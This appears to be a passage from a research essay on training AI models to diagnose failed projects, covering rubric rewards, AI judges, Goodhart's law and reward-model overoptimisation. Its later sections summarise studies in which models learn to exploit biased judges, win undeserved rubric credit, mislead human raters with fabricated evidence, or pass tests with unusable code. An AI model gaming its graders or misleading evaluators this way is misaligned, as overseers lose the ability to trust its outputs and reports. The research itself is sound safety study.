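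- People must have an **adequate opportunity to learn** those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

People can develop skill even when luck affects the outcome. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment with valid cues, because good play reliably improves a player's chances without guaranteeing a win. They also think that a burning building shows signs that it is about to collapse, and that a very ill baby shows signs an experienced nurse can learn to recognise. They see no such regularity in long-term political events.

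Software projects probably meet the condition about cues, at least partly. HealthCare.gov's managers received 18 written warnings before the launch, and untested software and changing requirements plausibly make trouble more likely in general. But the same warning can mean different things in different projects, as thin testing does under the billing rule.

Project managers have a much worse opportunity to learn. A manager whose large projects last two years each will finish about 15 of them in a thirty-year career. The feedback arrives late, people may dispute whether the project succeeded, and the manager never sees how the launch would have gone under a different plan.

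The same manager gets much better practice at smaller judgements. Hundreds of times, she can predict on Monday whether a task will be finished by Friday, then see whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a job's judgements but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman thinks that good feedback on short-term tasks can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones. A manager who is usually right about Friday deadlines may therefore be too confident in her theory of why the project failed.

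### Checkable but hard to repeat

A clear result isn't enough for training if the model can't practise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why AI systems had improved more slowly at using a computer, for example to shop online or file taxes, than at writing code, even though both can be checked. Online shopping, for instance, can be checked by whether the item arrives.

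Patel answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts at once in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A thousand copies of a coding model can each work on an identical copy of the software, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites instead, but Patel says this took a lot of labour. He expected computer use to improve quickly once AI systems could build the imitations themselves.

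Grindability is close to Karpathy's conditions that a task be resettable and efficient, and Patel's example is useful because it separates these conditions from automatic scoring. The example is only suggestive evidence, since Patel also mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good training data with images and the fact that video takes up a lot of a model's working memory.

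Running a business, winning a court case and winning an election are even harder to repeat. Each happens in the real world and may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it thousands of times with small variations to find out what worked. The same is true of a city following an adviser's lessons. Patel thinks models will need to learn much more from each experience, perhaps through self-distillation, in which a model trains itself to predict what it would have predicted after a long session of real work.

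In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little a model can learn from one long attempt. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A model learning to predict text can gain about 3 bits from each token (a word or piece of a word), but a model that gets only a pass or fail at the end of an attempt can gain at most 1 bit from the whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and a hundred times less for a million-token one. Ord concludes that the switch to this kind of training cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

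These are upper limits. Ord notes that marks for partial success could provide more than 1 bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. He also notes that much of the information in ordinary text has little value, while knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful.

The adviser would learn far less than the limit of 1 bit per project. Suppose half of projects follow the good lesson, and following it raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%. Learning whether a project succeeded then provides only about 0.002 bits of information about whether it followed the lesson. Nearly all of the remaining information reflects luck and other people's decisions. Ord's main concern is how much computing is needed, but the adviser could write its report in minutes, so the developer would run short of projects and years instead.

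### How people learn from so few cases

People seem to acquire judgement from this poor feedback. No manager has seen one lesson applied to 1,560 projects, yet some managers have a reputation for knowing why projects fail. If they can learn from 15 projects, perhaps a model can too.

One possible explanation is that people learn more from each case. Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person. A manager also learns from much more than whether a project succeeded or failed. She sees a change on Monday cause a missed test on Thursday, asks the engineers what happened, and already knows a good deal about how people behave under pressure. Kahneman and Klein note that fire commanders learn from fires they have only imagined or discussed with colleagues, as well as from real ones.

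If this explanation is right, the problem is reducing the project to one number, and a model that read the full records could learn from the same details. Patel says models already learn far more efficiently from what they read during a session than from changes to their parameters. How well a model can learn this way from failed projects depends partly on how far skills from checkable tasks carry over.

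Another possible explanation is that managers are less skilled than they think. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The recurring failures at the space research centre suggest that software engineers may have the same difficulty.

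Each explanation is probably true of a different part of the job. A manager may be very good at noticing that a team is in trouble but poor at saying which general lesson would prevent the next failure. If so, a model could match her at drawing lessons without being very good at it.

A model could also combine results from far more projects than any manager will see. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or statistical rule. The rule did better in 63, the experts did better in eight, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think rules have an advantage when cues are weak because rules use them consistently. They add that a rule needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change too quickly. An industry that shared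 honest records of thousands of projects might meet these requirements, but the records would be a more reliable guide to which projects tend to fail than to which lessons would have saved them.

Premise 5 is therefore right about an adviser whose only reward comes from one city's later projects, unless the adviser's lessons have very large effects. The premise is weaker if many organisations pool their results and assign lessons at random, and it doesn't apply to short-term judgements that can soon be checked. The adviser could get thousands of rewards for predicting which tasks will be late by Friday, but a good record on those predictions wouldn't show that it could explain why the project collapsed.

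## Rubrics and AI judges as graders

Premise 6 is that substitute graders fail when developers train a model against them. One reason is that the model may learn to game the grader. But a grader that marks badly from the start is also no use, so the first questions are how these graders work and how often they are right before any training.

The simplest substitute grader is an AI judge with a short instruction. The developer shows a language model a question and an answer and asks for a mark from 1 to 10, or shows it two answers and asks which is better. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several known biases. Judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and in a comparison they may favour the first answer. They also struggle to mark answers to questions they couldn't solve. This last weakness matters most for the billing project, because a judge that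 can't work out why the system collapsed may mark each diagnosis by how convincing it sounds.

A rubric replaces the question of whether a report is good with smaller questions for the judge, such as whether the report gives the right date for the start of testing.

### From a reference answer to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train one small model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Their basic method has four steps.

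1. For each question, a stronger language model reads a reference answer and writes a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.
2. The stronger model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
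4. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and GRPO compares the 16 rewards in the usual way.

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has one essential criterion for applying the formula and another for recommending about 150. An answer that stopped at 780 would meet only the first.

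If a rubric has a single criterion, such as matching a known answer, training on it is the same as training on a verifiable reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes developers adding rubrics even where a right answer exists, for example to penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, so that it combines the criteria itself. This version did best. Compared with the same starting model trained on marks from an AI judge that had no rubric, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

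The same AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench answers afterwards, so some of the larger gain may reflect that judge's biases. This can't explain the smaller gain, because GPQA-Diamond has known answers.

A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer.

| How the judge marked answers in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
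|---|---|---|
| Single mark, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Single mark, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 percentage points to the trained model's score, and the two together added 12. A rubric can therefore help a developer working on contested failures even when nobody has a reference answer. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as the best AI-written ones, at 34.8%.

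When the cause of a failure is contested, a reference answer may favour one side. If a model wrote a rubric from GAO's report on HealthCare.gov, the rubric would probably reward answers that blame changing requirements, whereas a rubric based on the inspector general's report would probably reward those that blame weak leadership.

### A rubric for the billing project

Suppose a developer writes four criteria for reports on the billing project, with weights that add up to 10. Report X blames the fixed date and recommends that legislators change the law. Report Y blames the thin testing and recommends that the team protect its testing time.

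| Criterion | Weight | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an accurate timeline | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives evidence for each claim | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Names the fixed date as the main cause | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends something the team can change | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The reports tie at 7 out of 10. If they are the only two in their group, the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the developer changes the last two weights to 4 and 2, report X scores 8 and report Y scores 6, so X gets an advantage of +1 and Y gets −1. Weights of 2 and 4 reverse the result. Even weights of 3.1 and 2.9 would give X the full +1.

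Weights mattered much less in the medical experiments. The trained model scored 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% when Gunjal and colleagues removed them. But these scores are averages over many questions, and most pairs of answers probably differ on several criteria, whereas Reports X and Y differ only on the two that people would argue about.

An AI judge can apply the first two criteria by comparing the timeline with the project's schedule and checking whether each claim cites a document, although it may be harder to tell whether the document supports the claim. The city's lawyer and the contractor's engineer would both accept these criteria, and a model trained on them would learn not to invent events.

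The third criterion favours one side, since the engineer would accept it but the lawyer would not. The fourth suits the purpose of a manager planning the next project, but not that of a legislator who wants to know whether the law was a mistake. Everyone can agree that X meets the third criterion and Y doesn't, and still disagree about whether that criterion belongs in the rubric or how much it should count.

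The developer can narrow this dispute. A third report could name the date as the main cause and still recommend protecting the testing time. It would score 10, so training would favour it over both X and Y. The developer could also replace the third criterion with "explains which projects it is comparing this one with, and why", which the lawyer's report and the engineer's report could both meet. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh a clear comparison against a usable recommendation, but neither report would lose marks for its conclusion.

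### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

When several AI judges apply the same criterion differently, its wording may be unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewriting such criteria makes judges more accurate, using five judges from three companies. An editor model split each rubric into smaller criteria and rewrote the ones on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

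On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65. Agreement was 0.57 after rewriting other criteria and 0.56 after splitting the rubric without rewriting anything. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

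The billing rubric suggests why. Five judges might disagree about whether asking legislators to amend the law counts as "something the team can change". An editor could rewrite the criterion to include or exclude such requests, and either version would get the judges to agree. Their disagreement shows that the wording is unclear, but not which reading the city intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

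AI judges can also misapply clear criteria. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions to get more context. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response did this and should fail, but then marked it as meeting the criterion.

### Starting from experts' marks

Human labels can also shape a rubric from the start. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked whether an AI judge using the rubric could tell strong examples from weak ones and rank them as the experts did.

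The reward combined the judge's marks with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. It gave different scores to attempts within the same group in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward, so the model could learn from many more groups. Search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. Because the reward had two parts, these gains don't show how much the experts' rubric contributed.

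A developer could do the same with 100 past diagnoses, and the check before training would take little effort. The method would work only as well as experts can explain their grades, and only if they broadly agree. If half preferred one diagnosis and half preferred another, no rubric could match them all.

### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the criteria gradually. A fixed copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and each answer's score on that criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A new criterion joins every 100 training steps and takes half of the total weight, while the earlier ones share the other half equally. The researchers change the criteria and weights during training partly to make the grader harder to game.

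People preferred the trained model's short stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved on the original model by 14.6% and did better than training with a separate rubric for each question. The model improved without human labels or a stronger judge, because choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one.

The order of the criteria now determines their weights. In the billing rubric, the last criterion added would get a weight of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each. Report Y would score higher if the criterion about recommendations came last, and report X if the one about the fixed date did. A developer who treated the order as a technical detail would decide the dispute without noticing.

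### Keeping more than the score

A single score doesn't identify which part of a model's answer was at fault. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications. Their grader gives each application an overall score and identifies the code that probably caused each failure. If the application scores below its group's average, training discourages that code three times as strongly as unrelated code. If it scores above average, training encourages the code with no known faults slightly more than the rest.

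The trained model passed 41.25% of the checks on a benchmark of web applications, 14.4 percentage points more than before this stage of training. For a report on the billing project, the same approach could penalize a wrong date in the timeline more than the accurate paragraphs around it. It would help less with the paragraph that names a main cause, because someone would first have to decide that the paragraph was wrong.

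AI judges seem able to locate faults in both code and text. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) links each criterion to a step in the model's reasoning. The AI judge and human annotators agreed on whether an answer met a criterion 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76). When both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. But the human annotators were two of the paper's authors, who may have shared assumptions about the rubric that outsiders would not.

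### Marks for describing the symptom

Some automatic graders compare an answer's wording with a reference instead of using a judge. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can work for diagnoses. They collected 950 public reports of failures at five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. Language models read a summary of each failure and predicted its root cause. Three metrics measured how many words or phrases the prediction shared with the engineers' explanation, and a fourth used a language model to compare the meanings of the two texts.

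In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests. Engineers had traced the problem to a configuration change in the system that spreads traffic across servers. The model's answer was a failure in the file upload function, probably caused by "the backend service, API, or database". This mostly repeated the symptom, but it scored highly because it shared terms such as "file upload" with the correct explanation. Tran and colleagues point out that engineers often describe a failure as "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. A model can copy A from the summary and score well without identifying B.

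The researchers also checked 375 predictions by hand and found that 26.4% were correct. GPT-4.1 was right in 34 of 125 cases, although its average score for similarity of meaning was about 80 out of 100 or higher on all five services. Anyone who mistook that score for a percentage of correct answers would think the model was good at diagnosis. The models are old by now, so the 26.4% is a poor guide to current ones, but the weakness of the metrics doesn't depend on the models' age.

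The engineers' explanations are imperfect too. Companies choose what to disclose, so a predicted cause marked wrong may be a real one that the report left out.

Checking whether a system found the right code avoids the problem of wording, but it doesn't reliably show whether the system's explanation is right. For the mining-truck incidents, Seegers and colleagues recorded whether the system pointed to code that the engineers later changed. This check agreed with the experts' verdicts in only 8 of 12 incidents. In three of the others, the system named the right file or module, but neither expert accepted its explanation. In the fourth, it named none of the 17 files changed in the repair, yet both experts accepted its top hypothesis.

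### AI judges and experts

AI judges are better than word counts at recognising a correct diagnosis, at least for small software faults. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared AI judges with 12 people who rated 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed closely with the people about whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with the repair, but less closely about whether it was brief enough.

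In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), an AI judge graded plans for solving programming problems, with a correct solution for reference. It agreed strongly with an expert about whether a plan was right, moderately about why a wrong plan was wrong, and less about how serious the error was. This is discouraging for diagnosing a failure, where people often agree on the causes but argue about how much each one mattered.

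The truck incidents come closer to a contested diagnosis. The two experts knew how engineers had fixed each fault, but they gave the same rating to only 31% of the hypotheses (alpha = 0.33), partly because one was stricter than the other.

Two AI judges rated the same hypotheses. In all 12 incidents, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the more lenient expert on whether any of the top three hypotheses was acceptable, although it gave exactly the same rating only 28% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted a hypothesis in only five incidents and was slightly closer to the stricter expert. The judges did not resolve the experts' disagreement, so a developer who used only one would have adopted a strict or a lenient standard, perhaps without knowing it. Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the hypotheses, which may partly explain its leniency.

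Law offers larger samples. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, for a kappa of 0.59.

How well AI judges do depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people on answers to questions about culture. When the rubric covered something verifiable, the judges agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. Even the 88% represents only modest agreement, because the correlation between the people was just 0.47.

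### Comparing reports instead of marking them

Rubrics may also be a poor way to collect experts' opinions. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers marked answers to 30 legal tasks with rubrics and also compared the answers in pairs. The researchers had generated the answers at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The order from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the order from the rubric scores.

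*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, gives reasons for caution. The researchers had created the quality levels by changing a model's instructions, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, as reports X and Y do, and rubrics are designed to pick up such differences. Nobody had tested these particular rubrics on graded answers first. A comparison also gives no reasons and can't show whether either answer is good enough to use. The review also cites a study of American law exams in which an AI judge that compared answers using a rubric did as well as one that marked them separately.

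A developer could therefore ask judges to compare X and Y on each criterion and give a reason each time, although *SoK* notes that nobody has tested a close version of this. It might make the marks for the timeline and the evidence more accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether to grade for the lawyer's purpose or the engineer's.

Giving graders better information might help more. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why physicians disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. This suggests giving every grader of the billing project the schedule, the change requests and the purpose of the report. But such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most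 of the rest was specific to individual cases, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

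## How training against an imperfect grader goes wrong

An AI judge that marks most reports on failed projects as an expert would can still be unsafe to train against, because training changes the reports it has to mark. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Premise 6 is that this applies to all substitute graders and that training against them fails.

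Goodhart's law covers two problems. The answer with the best grade tends to be one that the grader overrated by chance, so the grade is higher than the work deserves. Training can also teach a model to produce what the grader overrates. The model then does this in every answer, which can make its work worse.

### Picking the luckiest answer

Suppose a model writes 100 reports on the billing project and the city keeps the one with the highest grade. Each grade is the report's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grades then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning grade averages about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

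Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a grade is real. With both means at 0, it is:

expected true quality = grade × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Both variances are 1 here, so half of the winning grade of 3.5 is luck, and the report's true quality is about 1.8. That is still better than about 96% of what the model writes, but a perfect grader would have picked a report with a true quality of about 2.5. With a worse grader, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winning grade rises to 5.6 and the true quality falls to 1.1. Choosing from more reports still helps. The original grader's top choice from 10,000 reports has a true quality of about 2.7.

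This depends on very large errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and the largest error in a batch can be far larger than everything else. Suppose the two largest errors among the 100 reports are 50 and 20, while every report's true quality is within 3 points of the average. The report with the error of 50 wins whatever its quality. Since the errors are unrelated to quality, the winner is on average no better than a report the city picked at random.

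*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the grader's errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, then raising the minimum grade for choosing an answer eventually brings the average quality of the chosen answers back to where it started. If the tails are light enough, average quality keeps rising. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove the danger, because a model can raise its average grade without limit by giving answers with enormous grades so rarely that its behaviour hardly changes.

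Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found little sign of heavy tails, although they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A rubric score between 0 and 1 can't be off by 50. The advantage formula also limits the effect of one extreme grade. In a group of 16, a single answer whose grade far exceeds the rest gets an advantage of at most √15, or about 3.9, whether its error is 50 or 5,000. For a developer who trains on rubrics, small errors that the model can repeat are therefore a greater risk than rare, huge ones.

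### Errors a model can learn to repeat

In the example with 100 reports, a higher grade always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that this stops being true in training. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the language model's answers with the large one as well. Both scores rose at first, but the large model's score later fell while the small model's kept rising.

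They fitted curves to the large model's score, which they treated as the true score. The variable *d* is how far the language model has moved from its starting behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

- Picking the best of *n* answers: true score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

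The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation pulls the score down. When the developer picks the best of *n* answers, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted at *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training against them could go further before the true score declined.

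Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and the researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to methods that train on preferences directly.

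These experiments used small graders by today's standards, but recent work with AI judges shows the same pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers that praised themselves. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned to exploit a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature the judge favoured. On medical questions, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two settings the model produced the favoured feature too rarely for training to strengthen it.

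### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions without deliberately planting a bias. They used either a weaker or a stronger AI judge to apply the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading AI models whether the answers met the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three models rejected.

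| AI judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the model was mostly learning how to get undeserved marks. Its score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, often accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. If a rubric for the billing project asked for the date of the late changes and the reason for them, such a judge might give full marks for the date alone.

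Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a steeper decline. On science questions, the score a stronger judge gave their trained model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The training reward averaged about 95% over the last 200 steps, so a developer watching only that number would have thought the run had gone well.

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model before and after training with the stronger judge. The three leading AI models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. After training, the answers scored about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

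The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. People can list what a good report should contain, but listing every way a report might mislead is much harder. These comparisons used AI models as the final judges, and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. They also didn't test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

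### When people do the grading

Using human graders may not help if a model can learn to persuade them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 35 people with experience of reading tasks three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

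Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often than before.

| Task and reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
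| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, they report that the software cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

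Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences. This time they used the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign that the model was exploiting the grader. When they again withheld the passages missing from the original experiment but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but the figures in the table are poor evidence of how often this happens when the training works properly.

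A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team, which says it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long document for every answer. This is a weak defence of the word "standard" in the original paper, which hadn't mentioned the choice, but it fairly describes how people often read reports on failed projects. A city councillor who has ten pages of diagnosis and no time to read the project's records is in much the same position as that reward model.

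*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that answers can win approval without being honest. Training on feedback brought the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%, but on one of the study's benchmarks, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric and more unverified claims.

### One culprit and nothing to contradict it

Diagnoses are especially vulnerable to this kind of failure. If a model writes a faulty fix for the double billing of households that move, the next test or the next month's bills will reveal the fault. But if it wrongly blames the project's failure on inadequate testing alone, the error may go uncorrected. The next launch may succeed only because its date was flexible, and everyone involved will then be more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

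A report that blames a single cause is also easier to follow than one about three events that combined, so a model could learn to supply the kind of root cause that Cook warned against. None of the experiments above tested this directly. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of an AI system's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation. When the explanation only supported the answer, a high share of the answers people accepted were wrong. This share was lowest when people saw points for and against the answer. That is some reason to reward reports that give the case against their own conclusion, provided the model doesn't learn to add weak objections for show.

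Fact-checking would catch the crudest tricks, such as fabrication. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that as models were trained to persuade, their fabrications became easier for another model to identify, while the trained models themselves became worse at recognising them. But a diagnosis can be one-sided without containing a false statement. For example, a report could spend nine pages accurately describing a project's thin testing and only one line on its fixed deadline.

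A grader can also reward the style of a diagnosis. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score from an AI judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the program added an instruction to open every explanation with a block of text full of them. This raised the scores but didn't make the explanations more informative.

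### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Organisations had this trouble with people long before they had it with AI. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called it the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalized the idea in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, higher pay for measured results draws effort away from everything else. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. They showed that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus when an important part of the job can't be measured.

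Suppose the rubric for the billing project gives marks for the timeline and the evidence but none for explaining how the three events combined. If the report has a length limit, every extra date leaves less room for the explanation. Giving every report the same reward would remove the incentive to replace explanation with dates, but the model would learn nothing from it. The closest the developer can come is to train for a shorter time.

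Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with incomplete contracts in 2018. No contract can cover every situation, but law and custom fill many of the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no extra reward for avoiding the vase. A language model learns many human customs from its training text, so its reward function needs fewer explicit terms than the robot's. Even so, Mahmoud and colleagues' model became less accurate when trained with a rubric that seldom penalised errors.

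Software tests also miss problems that would stop a project from accepting the code. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes giving 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to a system running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and none was ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

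*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. After allowing for this inconsistency, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was untidy, and some didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

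Neither study shows that training on tests caused the gap. In the smaller one, poor documentation was about as common in code that failed the tests as in code that passed. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models also had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, which human programmers usually have. But programming is one of the best examples of a task with a checkable reward, and even in programming the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted.

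### How much the remedies help

A better judge has helped most in the experiments so far. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weaker judge and 0.31 with the stronger one. Both judges used the same rubric, so reducing the remaining loss may require a better rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins.

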